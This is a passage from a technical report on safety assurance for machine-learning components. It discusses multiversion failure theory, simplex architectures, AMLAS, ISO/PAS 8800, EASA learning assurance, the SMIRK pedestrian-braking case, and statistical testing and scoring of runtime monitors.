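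The guidance recommends pairing the first system with one that is simpler and as different as possible. Its example is a single switch with relay logic, which has no software and reduces risk by a factor of only about 130. The nominal combined reduction is a factor of 430,000, though the true figure will be somewhat lower. Adding a weak system that fails for different reasons can reduce risk more than adding a second copy of a strong one.

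Both safeguards must also be able to perform the safety function in time. The guidance warns against pairing a high-pressure sensor with a high-liquid-level sensor, because the vessel could exceed its pressure limit before the level sensor detects anything.

### What the diversity results show

In the 1980s software engineers hoped to avoid shared errors by having separate teams write the same program. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, showed why separate teams do not guarantee separate failures. They gave each input *x* a difficulty θ(*x*), the probability that a program written by a randomly chosen team fails on it. The chance that two such programs fail together is then

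P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is what simple multiplication gives. The variance cannot be negative, so on average two programs fail together at least as often as multiplication predicts, and exactly as often only if every input is equally difficult. They can fail together more often even if the teams never talk to each other or share any code, because some inputs are hard for everyone.

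Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. They had 27 versions written and ran each on a million test cases. The versions failed together far too often for independence to be plausible.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, considered two different development methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty:

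P(both fail) = (average of θ₁ × average of θ₂) + covariance of θ₁ and θ₂.

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the inputs that one method fails on are easy for the other, the two fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose a car drives in fog 1% of the time. A camera network misses 0.1% of obstacles in clear weather and 40% in fog, and a second camera network, trained separately, has the same miss rates. A radar misses 0.5% in clear weather and 0.1% in fog. Each of the three misses about 0.5% overall. Assume their misses are independent within each kind of weather.

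| Pair | Joint misses predicted by multiplying | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|
| Camera network and camera network | about 25 per million | about 1,600 per million |
| Camera network and radar | about 25 per million | about 9 per million |

These pairs cannot be told apart by their overall miss rates alone. Training two networks from different starting points probably achieves little if they learn from the same images. A different type of sensor is more likely to give negative covariance, although the radar will have difficult cases of its own.

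These formulas describe averages over the programs a method might produce, so a particular pair can do better or worse. They show why an assessor should not assume independence, but the assessor must still base a particular monitor's credit on how it performs on the errors of the model it monitors.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012) found a case where multiplying is legitimate. *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"* pairs a complex channel with one so simple that it may contain no design faults at all. If the simple channel is perfect, the two never fail together. If it is imperfect, one can assume the worst, that it fails whenever the complex one does. This gives

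P(both fail) ≤ P(complex channel fails) × P(simple channel is imperfect).

Whether the simple channel has a fault does not depend on which demand arrives, so the two probabilities can be multiplied. If the complex channel fails once in 1,000 demands and the simple channel has a 5% chance of containing any fault, the probability that both fail on a given demand is at most 0.00005.

That is the same number as in the faulty calculation above, but the 5% is now the chance that the monitor contains any fault, rather than the share of events it misses. For a learned monitor known to miss 5% of events, the chance of a fault is 1, so the bound is 0.001, which is no improvement on the model alone. The result favours monitors simple enough to prove correct.

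Even then, the assessor's doubts about the two channels may be linked. For example, if both channels are based on the same description of the hazard and that description is wrong, both could fail. The calculation therefore needs an extra allowance for shared misunderstandings. Hardware breakdowns also need separate treatment.

### Simplex architectures

The *simplex architecture*, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered for control systems, pairs a complex controller with a simple one whose behaviour engineers have verified. The complex controller, which may be learned, runs the system most of the time. A monitor hands control to the simple controller if the system approaches an unsafe state, and it has to do so early enough for the simple controller to recover. The safety argument can then credit the monitor and the simple controller without giving the complex controller any credit.

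This works well when engineers can describe the unsafe states exactly, for instance as a set of speeds and positions. Detecting obstacles is harder. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan et al., 2026) describes an earlier design, Perception Simplex, that partly solves this problem for self-driving cars. Its safety layer contains no learned software. It uses lidar and a geometric method that provably detects any obstacle above a minimum height, which increases with distance. This sets a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time. If the learned software misses an obstacle that the safety layer has detected, the safety layer stops the car.

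Perception Simplex can be overcautious. Its safety layer has no lane information, so it may make an emergency stop for a vehicle parked in the next lane. The learned software locates the lanes, but safety standards prohibit the safety layer from using that software's unverified outputs.

Bansal and colleagues propose to relax this prohibition. Their safety layer takes lane boundaries from the learned software and uses them to sort obstacles. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores the rest. Which learned outputs the safety layer may use depends on how they relate to the function it is checking, in this case obstacle detection:

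- It may use an output if neither function feeds into the other. Bansal and colleagues place lane detection here.
- It may not use an output that feeds into obstacle detection, because a single error could then corrupt both the detector and its check.
- They also exclude outputs that depend on obstacle detection, because these would create a loop that their analysis does not cover.

When the learned software proposes an unsafe action, the safety layer can also send back the constraint that the action violates and ask for another proposal. This feedback adds little risk, because the safety layer accepts the new action only if it passes verification and otherwise takes its own safe action.

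The use of lane boundaries is more debatable. Bansal and colleagues prove that the car remains safe if obstacle detection is the only function that fails. They argue that relying on lane boundaries adds no risk, because wrong boundaries would make the car unsafe anyway, much as broken brakes would. This is partly convincing, but a lane error that may be harmless by itself on an empty stretch of road could, in the new design, cause the safety layer to ignore a stationary car ahead.

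Bansal and colleagues also calculate what happens when lane and obstacle detection fail together. Suppose a lane error alone has a 20% chance of causing a failure, a missed obstacle has a 50% chance when nothing corrects it, and a lane error has a 50% chance of corrupting the safety layer. Their formulas then give a failure probability of 20% with Perception Simplex, 40% with the new design, and 60% with no safety layer. They call the added risk marginal, which is true only if such double failures are rare or lane errors seldom affect the safety layer.

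Double failures may not be rare. This analysis treats lane and obstacle detection as independent because neither feeds into the other, but they use the same camera and lidar data, and in the main experiments one end-to-end model produces both. Fog or glare could degrade both at once, which is the problem Eckhardt and Lee described. The experiments could not show this because they simulated clear daylight with working sensors and assumed that the lane boundaries were correct.

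The guarantee also assumes that obstacles stand still or move away from the car, so neither version would guarantee a stop for a pedestrian walking across the road, like the one in the Uber crash. Bansal and colleagues describe crossing traffic as an open problem.

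## Whether a learned component can be trusted with a safety function

The limits on credit apply to any safeguard, but learned software has a more basic problem. Engineers normally show that safety software does its job by tracing each requirement to code and tests, and they cannot complete that trace for a trained model.

Suppose a robot is programmed with written rules to stop when something interrupts a light beam around its work area. An assessor can trace the requirement to the lines of code that implement it, and then to the tests that exercise those lines. The assessor can also work backwards from the code to find any that serves no requirement.

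The code of a neural network that recognises people only does arithmetic, and the same code could be used in a network that recognises forklifts. The two networks would differ in their parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Even a fairly small detector has about 7.5 million parameters, and no single one implements "detect a person". If the network misses people in yellow jackets, developers cannot find a faulty line of code to correct. They can retrain it on more images of people in yellow jackets, but this may also change its output for other images.

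The requirement is also hard to write down. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a "semantic gap" between what people mean by a task such as recognising pedestrians and the explicit requirements that developers can test. Developers often leave the requirement implicit in the training data. This is convenient for everyday cases, but the data may contain few or no examples of the rare events that matter most for safety.

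### The case for keeping learned software out

One response is to give learned software no safety credit and surround it with conventional safeguards. Proponents argue that even if learned software performs well, nobody can yet show this to the standard that a safety function needs, whereas engineers know how to do so for a light beam and a relay. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, calls it an open question how to verify and validate machine-learning subsystems in safety-critical applications.

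Supporters often cite IEC 61508-3, the software part of the functional safety standard. According to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chipmaker Analog Devices, the standard does not recommend AI above SIL 1 and is neutral about it at SIL 1.

Developers may still use a technique that the standard does not recommend if they justify it and the assessor agrees. The entry is narrower than the summary suggests. Its title in the 2010 edition is "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", which refers to software that works out how to respond to faults, and it does not clearly cover a neural network that detects people. The rest of the standard is probably the bigger obstacle, since most of its methods assume that someone can specify, review and trace the software.

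IEC has been preparing a third edition. The consultancy Gofore (2025) lists support for object-oriented programming and clearer rules on diagnostics among the improvements. It is unclear whether the AI entry will change, and detailed requirements for AI seem more likely to come from TS 22440, the unfinished successor to TR 5469.

Other standards bodies have been cautious too. ISO (2021) left AI-based safety systems, such as safety sensors, out of its report on machine learning in machinery. According to iTeh's *Railway Applications*, a planned amendment to EN 50716, Europe's railway software standard, would acknowledge the potential of AI and machine learning in areas that are not safety-critical.

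Keeping learned software out of the safety function works well for the robot. The light beam stops it when anyone walks in, whatever they are wearing. A learned detector can still prevent unnecessary stops by slowing the robot earlier, and the beam works even if the detector fails.

But some hazards have no good conventional safeguard. Light beams can't be placed around every pedestrian, and a geometric lidar check can detect an obstacle but can't identify it as a person about to step into the road. Withholding credit from a learned component also does not end reliance on it, as the gas plant's alarm filter showed. Designers still have to check that the conventional safeguards work when the learned component behaves incorrectly.

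### The case for allowing credit

The alternative is to allow credit when a specific argument covers the component's data, training, verification and limits of use. Supporters can point out that a trace shows only that the code matches the specification, which may be wrong, as it often was in the British study of control-system incidents. For a task such as recognising people, results on realistic images are arguably more direct evidence than a trace.

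Refusing credit also has a drawback. If a car maker can't count a pedestrian detector as a safeguard at all, it has less reason to fit one or maintain it properly, even where the only alternative is an inattentive driver.

The claim in such an argument has to be narrow. "This network detects pedestrians" is too broad. A better claim is that the network misses at most a stated share of upright pedestrians in daylight on a particular kind of road, and that something else handles the rest.

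The two sides disagree mainly about whether results on collected inputs can support claims about other inputs. The answer probably depends on how much risk reduction is claimed. Testing can plausibly show that a detector reduces risk by a factor of ten in a restricted setting. Showing a factor of 1,000 is much harder, because the evidence has to cover very rare failures. The case for a conventional safeguard is strong at that level.

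### AMLAS, stage by stage

Hawkins and colleagues developed AMLAS at the University of York as a method for building such an argument. It is mainly for models that are trained on labelled examples before deployment and do not keep learning in service. Each of its six stages produces a written argument that refers to the evidence.

In the first stage, engineers decide what the system needs from the component, before they consider any particular model. For example, when a car is 50 metres from a crossing, the component must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing and locate them correctly. The requirement can be less demanding if a conventional safeguard or a person shares the job, but with a person, the engineers have to allow for automation bias.

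The second stage turns this into requirements that developers can measure. For example, the model might have to detect anyone present with at least 93% accuracy, whatever the person's pose and across a defined range of lighting. Different errors need different limits, because mistaking a 40 mph sign for a 30 mph sign is less dangerous than mistaking it for a 70 mph sign. Domain experts or simulations then check whether a model that met these requirements would make the system safe.

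The third stage deals with data, which must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Hawkins and colleagues show how hard completeness is to achieve, using the example of a system that recognises 43 types of road sign. With seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of obstruction, there are 16,856 combinations. No practical data set will cover them all, so the developers have to identify the gaps and explain why they are acceptable.

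The developers train the model on one set of data and test it on another. Other people collect a third set for verification and try to find realistic ways to make the model fail. They keep the details from the developers, who could otherwise fix those particular examples without fixing the general weakness.

In the fourth stage, the developers train several candidate models, record the reasons for their choices and select one. If five models all meet the minimum accuracy for each type of object, but each is best at a different type, somebody has to decide which errors matter most.

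In the fifth stage, people who are sufficiently independent of the developers test the chosen model on the hidden data. They can also use mathematical proof, but the results may be hard to apply. For example, a proof that tiny changes to the pixels of one image don't change the model's output is little evidence of how well the model works in rain.

In the last stage, engineers put the model into the complete system and test that system in realistic scenarios. They list the errors they expect and design the system to tolerate them. For example, people do not vanish from the road, so the system can ignore a pedestrian's disappearance if it lasts only a few frames. Engineers must also monitor the assumptions behind the argument. If the model was tested only in daylight, the car could measure the light level and hand control back to the driver when it gets too dark.

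AMLAS in effect replaces the trace from requirement to code with one from requirement to data to test results. This usefully makes the argument much easier to criticise, but nobody can show why the training data produced the behaviour seen in testing. Hawkins and colleagues also treat the acceptable level of risk as an input from the wider safety process. A team could therefore complete all six stages carefully and still produce a detector too weak for its job because someone set the target too low.

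### ISO/PAS 8800 and learning assurance

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, published in December 2024, connects AI to the two existing automotive standards, ISO 26262 for malfunctions and ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies. It covers much of the same material as AMLAS but adds more on analysing the causes of AI errors, on the software tools used in development and on what the car maker must do once the car is on the road. Like AMLAS, it leaves the developer to set numerical targets.

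"PAS" stands for publicly available specification, which ISO can publish with less agreement than a full standard needs. ISO has to convert a PAS into a standard or withdraw it within six years. As of October 2026, no full standard seems to have replaced this one.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the term *learning assurance* for planned, systematic work to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model will perform well enough on data it has not seen.

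Learning assurance separates the trained model from the version that runs on the aircraft. Engineers often compress or convert a network to fit the onboard computer, which can change some of its outputs, so they have to verify both versions. AMLAS also calls for checks on the target hardware, but EASA makes the conversion a separate step.

The main text is EASA's concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, the second issue of which came out in March 2024. Level 1 covers AI that assists people, and Level 2 covers AI that works with them as part of a team. EASA has since released a third issue for comment. It adds reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), symbolic AI and a third level.

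EASA has not finished its rules on AI, so applicants have detailed guidance in a concept paper but no settled regulation. Its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, covers Levels 1 and 2. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation. According to EASA's project outline, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the work responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

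### SMIRK, a complete safety case

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, applied AMLAS to SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system, and published the whole safety case with the software and data. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and its permitted conditions are very easy: a rural road on a clear day, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who is upright.

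A radar first finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds. A neural network then examines the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second learned component, called an *autoencoder*, checks whether the image looks familiar. It compresses the image and tries to rebuild it. It does this well for images like those in its training data and badly for others, so a large rebuilding error suggests unfamiliar input. If the detection passes this check and a final one against simple written rules, such as that a pedestrian cannot be in mid-air, the car brakes.

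The hazard analysis identified two dangers. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, in which case the driver can still brake. It might also brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which the driver can't counteract. Borg and colleagues call this ghost braking, and the autoencoder is there to prevent it.

For the independent verification, engineers who had not developed the model tested it on 208,884 simulated images. The pedestrians were a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker, none of whom had appeared in training.

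| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector and autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per 100 images within 80 m | at most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses | at most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone produced too many false positives. The autoencoder solved this and rejected every cube and pyramid in the verification data, but it raised the number of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927.

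Borg and colleagues conclude that the system meets all its requirements, but their own figures cast doubt on this. The written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of five-image runs, while the results table uses a limit of 3%. The full system's rate is 2.3%, which is within the table's limit but exceeds the written one.

The other doubt is that the construction worker accounts for 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses, or 92%. All the additional misses happened within 50 metres. If he appears in about a third of the images at that range, as the totals suggest, SMIRK missed him in roughly 8% of those showing him, which is above the 7% limit. Borg and colleagues treat the child as the most difficult case and show that SMIRK meets the limits for that case, but they do not make the same calculation for the worker. The autoencoder probably rejected him because nobody in its training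 data was dressed like him.

Once SMIRK has rejected an object, it permanently treats that object as unfamiliar, so rejecting a person even once could stop the car from braking for them at all.

The tests of the complete system were more reassuring. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres ahead of the car. SMIRK never braked for a geometric shape. The car stopped for the construction worker in all four scenarios in which he appeared, but four scenarios are too few to rule out a problem that affects several per cent of images.

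Borg and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their evidence and warn against using SMIRK in a real vehicle. Almost nothing in the simulated scenery varied except the clouds. The unfamiliar objects were simple shapes such as cones and spheres, so the tests give little indication of how SMIRK would respond to a deer or a rubbish bin. Every pedestrian had the same radar signature. The autoencoder was also unreliable at close range, so the researchers switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away.

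The 93% target comes from an illustration in AMLAS, and the other performance targets largely come from earlier research on pedestrian detection. Borg and colleagues checked that the targets were workable for SMIRK, but did not derive them from a tolerated number of accidents. A car maker therefore can't use the safety case to determine how much risk reduction to credit to SMIRK.

In one respect, SMIRK still supports making specific arguments. An outsider can find these problems only because its requirements, data and results are all public, unlike those of most commercial safety cases.

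### The regress objection

SMIRK has a learned monitor because its learned detector was not good enough alone. An obvious objection is that if learned models cannot be trusted without a monitor, the learned monitor needs one too, and so on without end.

Conventional engineering has a similar problem, because a diagnostic circuit can fail without anyone noticing. Gofore reports that assessments often get stuck on "diagnostics of diagnostics". Engineers estimate how long a failed diagnostic could stay hidden and test it often enough to keep that time short, rather than endlessly adding circuits.

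The usual reply for learned systems is that a monitor can have a narrower task than the model it checks and can fail in different ways. In the daylight example, the pedestrian detector has to recognise people however much they vary in appearance, but its monitor only has to measure brightness. Engineers can specify that task completely and build the monitor without any learning, so the regress stops after one step.

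The reply fails when the monitor's task is as hard as the original one. To check whether the detector missed a person, a monitor must be able to detect people itself. SMIRK's autoencoder avoids this task by examining an image only after the detector has reported a pedestrian, so it cannot recover pedestrians the detector missed.

The reply also fails when both models share a weakness, such as training data with no images taken at dusk.

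Different failures are not always helpful either. The detector recognised the construction worker in nearly every image, so its failures and the autoencoder's were clearly different. But SMIRK brakes only if both accept the image, which means that their errors add up:

missed pedestrians = missed by the detector + found by the detector but rejected by the autoencoder.

Within 50 metres, this gives 165 + 2,762 = 2,927. A monitor that can veto a safety action reduces false alarms, but it can only increase missed detections. A monitor that can trigger the action by itself has the reverse effect. An assessor therefore has to ask which of the two errors a monitor can correct and which it can cause before crediting it.

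The regress can stop at a learned monitor if the plant claims only a modest risk reduction for it and can measure that reduction directly. For a larger claim, it has to stop at something engineers can verify by conventional means. The gas plant, for example, could add a written rule that the learned filter may never suppress an alarm once the gas concentration passes a set level. Engineers could trace that rule to a few lines of code and test it thoroughly. The plant would still rely on the filter for leaks below that level.

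## Testing a learned monitor before use

A plant operator who claims a modest risk reduction for a learned monitor has to measure that reduction. A supplier's accuracy figure from a benchmark, a standard set of labelled examples, is a poor substitute for a probability of failure on demand.

### Why accuracy is not a failure probability

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct. If 1% of the images in a test set show a danger, a monitor that never raises an alarm is 99% accurate but misses every danger. The missed detection rate is a better measure because it counts only the dangerous examples, but it still depends on which dangerous examples are in the test set.

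Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, show that a detector can perform much worse in rare conditions than its overall detection rate suggests. They trained an object detector on a large public set of driving images. It found 65% of the 24,650 people in the validation images, including 65% of those in clear daylight and 58% of those on rainy nights, but only 5 of the 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. Those 22 people were too few to noticeably affect the overall rate.

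Even the fog figure is weak evidence, because 5 out of 22 is compatible with a true detection rate from about 8% to 45%. Herd and colleagues therefore recommend separate estimates for each situation, each with its own uncertainty, and an overall figure that weights each situation by how often it occurs in operation.

### Frames and events

A camera-based detector produces an output for every frame, but one wrong output is usually not enough to cause an accident. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) describe a car approaching a stopped car. The tracking software loses the stopped car after the detector misses it nine times in a row, and five more consecutive misses, 14 in total, lead to a crash.

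Suppose the detector misses the stopped car in 23% of frames, roughly the rate in the safety case. If the misses are independent, the chance that it misses the car in 14 consecutive frames is 0.23¹⁴, or about one in a billion. If the detector misses a given car either in every frame or in none, the chance is 23%. The true figure lies somewhere between, and the per-frame miss rate alone cannot narrow the range.

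Salvi and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that every missed frame leads to a crash. They also assume that the car travels at 40 km/h and meets a stopped car every 500 metres, so their figures imply a crash about every three minutes. These assumptions are cautious, but the result doesn't help decide whether the car is safe enough.

For each operating condition, *The missing link* (2021) proposes a formula that connects errors in single frames to hazardous sequences of errors. It treats errors caused by rain or snow as independent of one another, given that rain or snow is falling. This may be true for drops that cross the sensor's view, which differ from frame to frame, but it is less plausible for water that stays on the lens.

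Frame counts can also overstate the danger. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) points out that a perception error can cause a collision only in a critical traffic situation, and that other components may mask the error.

An event-level test avoids these problems by counting each complete encounter as one demand, which the monitored system fails if it does not act in time. The encounter starts when the monitor could first detect the danger and ends when action would no longer help.

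### How many demands a claim needs

If a monitor fails with probability *p* on each demand, the chance that it handles *n* independent demands without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To support the claim that the failure probability is at most *p*, testers choose *n* so that a monitor no better than *p* would rarely pass. At confidence *C*, its chance of passing may be at most 1 − *C*:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − C, and so n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

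The table gives the results at 95% confidence. The last column shows the size of a test that allows one failure.

| Claimed probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor | Demands with no failure | Demands with one failure allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 29 | 46 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

The values in the third column are close to 3 divided by *p*. The 95% confidence level means that a monitor that fell just short of the claim would have had at most a 5% chance of passing, which is different from a 95% probability that this monitor meets the claim.

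Most plants could stage 29 demands, enough to show a risk reduction factor of ten, but few could stage the 29,956 needed to reach the top of the SIL 3 band. Plants can rarely wait for real events instead. The gas plant has a leak once in ten years, so 29 leaks would take 290 years. It has to simulate leaks, for example by releasing test gas at the detectors. To show that its filter hides at most 5% of genuine alarms, the plant must stage 59 alarms, and the filter must let all of them through.

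By the same formula, testing single images takes far fewer trials than testing whole taxi operations. In the aircraft example, 29 independent images with no miss would support Pai's limit of 10% missed images. Directly testing the target of fewer than 2 missed signs in 10,000 taxi operations would take about 15,000 operations without a miss. Relying on the smaller test assumes that errors in successive images are independent, so testers have to check this assumption on complete approaches to a sign.

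### What the calculation assumes

The formula is valid only if the demands are independent and occur in the test with the same frequencies as in real operation, the monitor does not change, and testers recognise every failure.

Even a large test set may not contain independent images. Dario and colleagues tested monitors for runway detection and found images of the same runway so similar that they kept each runway's images together in either the training or the validation set. Their test set has 2,212 images of 79 runways. If all the images were independent, a test with no failures would support a failure probability of at most about 0.14%. If all the images of a runway succeeded or failed together, the test would contain only 79 independent demands, and the supported bound would rise to about 3.7%.

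*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) calculates how passing tests affects an assessor's confidence when the assessor doubts that the tests are independent. In its example, the assessor starts out 75% confident that the software fails at most once in 100,000 demands, and wants to claim at most one failure in 10,000. As the software passes more tests, confidence in the claim first rises and then falls.

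A very long run of successful tests may mean that the monitor is reliable, but it may also mean that the tests are too easy or that the testers are missing failures. An assessor who gave these last two explanations any weight at the start will find them more convincing as the run continues. In some cases, a few failures leave the assessor more confident in the monitor than none would, because they show that the tests can produce a failure.

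Salako and Zhao find that this decline does not occur if there is a chance that the software has no faults. That exception is of little use for learned components, and they do not expect it to apply to self-driving software that relies on machine learning. An easier precaution is to plant known failures in the test records and check whether the testers find them.

### What one failure does to the claim

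If a monitor fails once in 2,995 demands, the test no longer supports a failure probability of 0.001, only one of about 0.0016. A test of about 4,740 demands can allow one failure, but the plant has to choose the longer test in advance. If the plant plans 2,995 demands and extends the test only after a failure, a monitor with a true failure probability of 0.001 has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

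After a monitor fails a test, developers may prefer to fix the fault, discard the old results and start again. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites earlier work showing that it is more conservative to keep the old successes and the failure, and to assume that the fix changed nothing.

One example is a claim that software has a 99% chance of handling its next 46 demands. If the assessor initially treats all failure probabilities as equally likely, the claim requires 4,602 demands without a failure, or 9,229 with one failure. The assessor could instead estimate only how likely the failure probability is to fall in each of three broad ranges, with the calculation assuming the worst within each range. For one choice of ranges, the required numbers of demands rise to 46,861 and 52,320. For some other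 choices, no amount of later success can make up for a single failure.

Retraining a learned monitor to fix one failure can make its other answers worse, so even assuming that the fix changed nothing may be optimistic. It is probably safer to test the retrained monitor on a full set of new demands, and to treat the old failure as evidence about how well the developers understand the task.

### What prior evidence can add

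Assessors usually have some evidence in a monitor's favour before its final test, such as simulation results. *Conservative Bayesian inference* lets them use that evidence without claiming to know more than it shows. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies the method to self-driving cars.

The assessor states a confidence *θ*, before the test, that the failure probability is no higher than a goal *ε*. The goal is stricter than the claim *p*. The calculation then takes the worst case consistent with that statement, which is that the monitor either only just meets the goal or is only just worse than the claim. After *n* demands without a failure,

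confidence in the claim = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Suppose the claim is 0.001 and the goal is 0.0001. An assessor who starts 90% confident needs about 830 demands to reach 95% confidence. One who starts 50% confident needs about 3,270, and one who starts 10% confident needs about 5,710. The ordinary formula requires 2,995, so prior evidence shortens this test only if it justifies an initial confidence above about 56%. (The comparison is loose, because the Bayesian figure is a probability that the claim is true and the ordinary figure is not.)

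The numbers are far larger for self-driving cars. The 2020 paper gives the number of miles without a death that would support the claim that a car is as safe as a human driver, when its makers aim for a car a hundred times safer. The ordinary method requires 275 million miles. The conservative method requires 69 million if initial confidence is 90% and 476 million if it is 10%.

The method cannot support any claim stricter than the goal, however long the test lasts. It also requires much more testing after a failure. In one example with a single death, an assessor with 90% initial confidence needs 3.9 billion test miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a Bayesian calculation that starts with all failure rates equally likely.

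The main difficulty is justifying the initial confidence. The 2020 paper suggests using the record of similar systems, simulations, or verification of simple backup channels that contain no machine learning. Such evidence might justify 90% confidence in a checker with a few written rules. Few learned monitors have a comparable record, and if a plant's operators guessed at 90%, they would cut testing by almost three quarters without good reason.

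### Scoring the monitored system

A monitor's own detection rate does not show how much it helps, because it may catch many errors simply by rejecting most of what it sees. Dario and colleagues instead score the monitor together with the model it checks:

- Safety gain is the share of all inputs on which the model is wrong and the monitor rejects the answer.
- Residual hazard is the share on which the model is wrong and the monitor accepts the answer.
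- Availability cost is the share on which the model is right and the monitor rejects the answer.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the model's own error rate. In one experiment, a small neural network looked for the runway in 2,212 synthetic landing images, and none of the runways had appeared in training. An image counted as an error if the network missed the runway, reported a false one or located it too imprecisely. The network was wrong on 20% of the images.

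They placed three monitors around the network. The first compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the permitted approach. The second rejected images whose brightness, saturation, amount of detail or number of edges was extreme compared with the training images. The third compared the network's internal values with those it had produced for correct detections in training. Converted into numbers of images, the result with all three was:

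| | Monitors accept | Monitors reject |
|---|---|---|
| Network right | 1,077 | 688 |
| Network wrong | 232 | 215 |

The monitors cut the number of undetected errors from 447 to 232, a factor of 1.9, by rejecting 903 images, or 41% of the total. Most of this safety gain came from using the network less. Rejecting 41% of images at random would have caught about 182 errors, compared with the 215 that the monitors caught. The network was still wrong on 18% of the images that the monitors accepted, compared with 20% of all images without the monitors.

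The next table makes the same comparison for each monitor.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct answers rejected | Errors caught by rejecting as many images at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 23% | 20% | 21% |
| Input image | 20% | 19% | 19% |
| Network's internal values | 20% | 8% | 11% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 41% |

Only the monitor of internal values did clearly better than chance. This result slightly understates the operating-conditions monitor's usefulness, because rejecting an image from outside the permitted conditions is reasonable even if the network is right about it.

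### What the landing monitors missed in degraded images

Dario and colleagues then altered the same images with excess brightness, fog, noise and two kinds of blur, each at three strengths. The operating-conditions monitor could not detect any of these alterations because the aircraft's position and attitude were unchanged.

In most cases, the input monitor now caught far more errors than the monitor of internal values. It caught every error in noisy images, but only because it rejected practically every noisy image. In heavy fog it rejected 95% of images, although the network was right on 71%. It also missed 81% and 85% of the errors at the two weaker strengths of frosted blur, which looks like a view through frosted glass.

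With the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images, and the monitor of its internal values missed 94% of those errors. A monitor that depends on the network's internal values is open to common-cause failure, because the same noise can disrupt both.

Dario and colleagues conclude that these monitors reject too many good answers for use in a safety-critical system. If the monitors handed control to the pilot at every rejection, the pilot would take over for two images in five.

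### A monitor with no safety gain

Salvi and colleagues designed their monitor to give explanations that people can read. It sorts driving images into groups by weather, scene, time of day and image quality, and learns a rule for each group about whether an object detector is reliable on those images. They call the monitor fuzzy because an image can belong partly to a group. After training on 6,127 images, the monitor had ten groups and linked two of them to unreliable detection. One of those two consisted of dark, low-contrast images of city streets on clear nights.

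Engineers can use such rules to exclude unsuitable conditions before deployment, and the researchers wrote a specification that does so. They then tested the monitor on the remaining 2,300 or so images and compared it with four alternatives. The table gives the results for misses that could lead to a collision with a stopped car.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
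| Fuzzy | 0 | 0.0050 | 0.032 |
| Neural network | 0.0048 | 0.0009 | 0.769 |
| Naive Bayes (a simple statistical classifier) | 0.0022 | 0.0035 | 0.391 |
| Decision tree | 0.0011 | 0.0038 | 0.396 |
| Random | 0.0015 | 0.0023 | 0.431 |

Salvi and colleagues claim in their abstract that the fuzzy monitor increases safety more than existing monitors while maintaining availability. The table supports only the availability claim. The monitor caught none of the hazardous misses, and it reduced availability only slightly because it rejected very little. Salvi and colleagues attribute the low safety gain to the excluded conditions, which left less for a monitor to catch. That is a fair point, but some hazardous misses remained.

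The neural network caught most of the hazardous misses, but it rejected 77% of the images, and rejecting that many at random would also have caught most of them.

The experiment is too small to rank the monitors. The rates correspond to only about a dozen hazardous images, but a claim of even a tenfold risk reduction needs 29 successes out of 29. The figures are also inconsistent. Every row uses the same object detector, so safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same total in each, but the totals range from 0.0038 to 0.0057.

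### What a test plan has to cover

The plan should state, before testing starts, how many demands it will include, how many failures it allows and what share of good answers the monitor may reject. Recordings of ordinary operation are the best source for the last of these, because staged dangers say nothing about false alarms. The plan then needs demands of several kinds:

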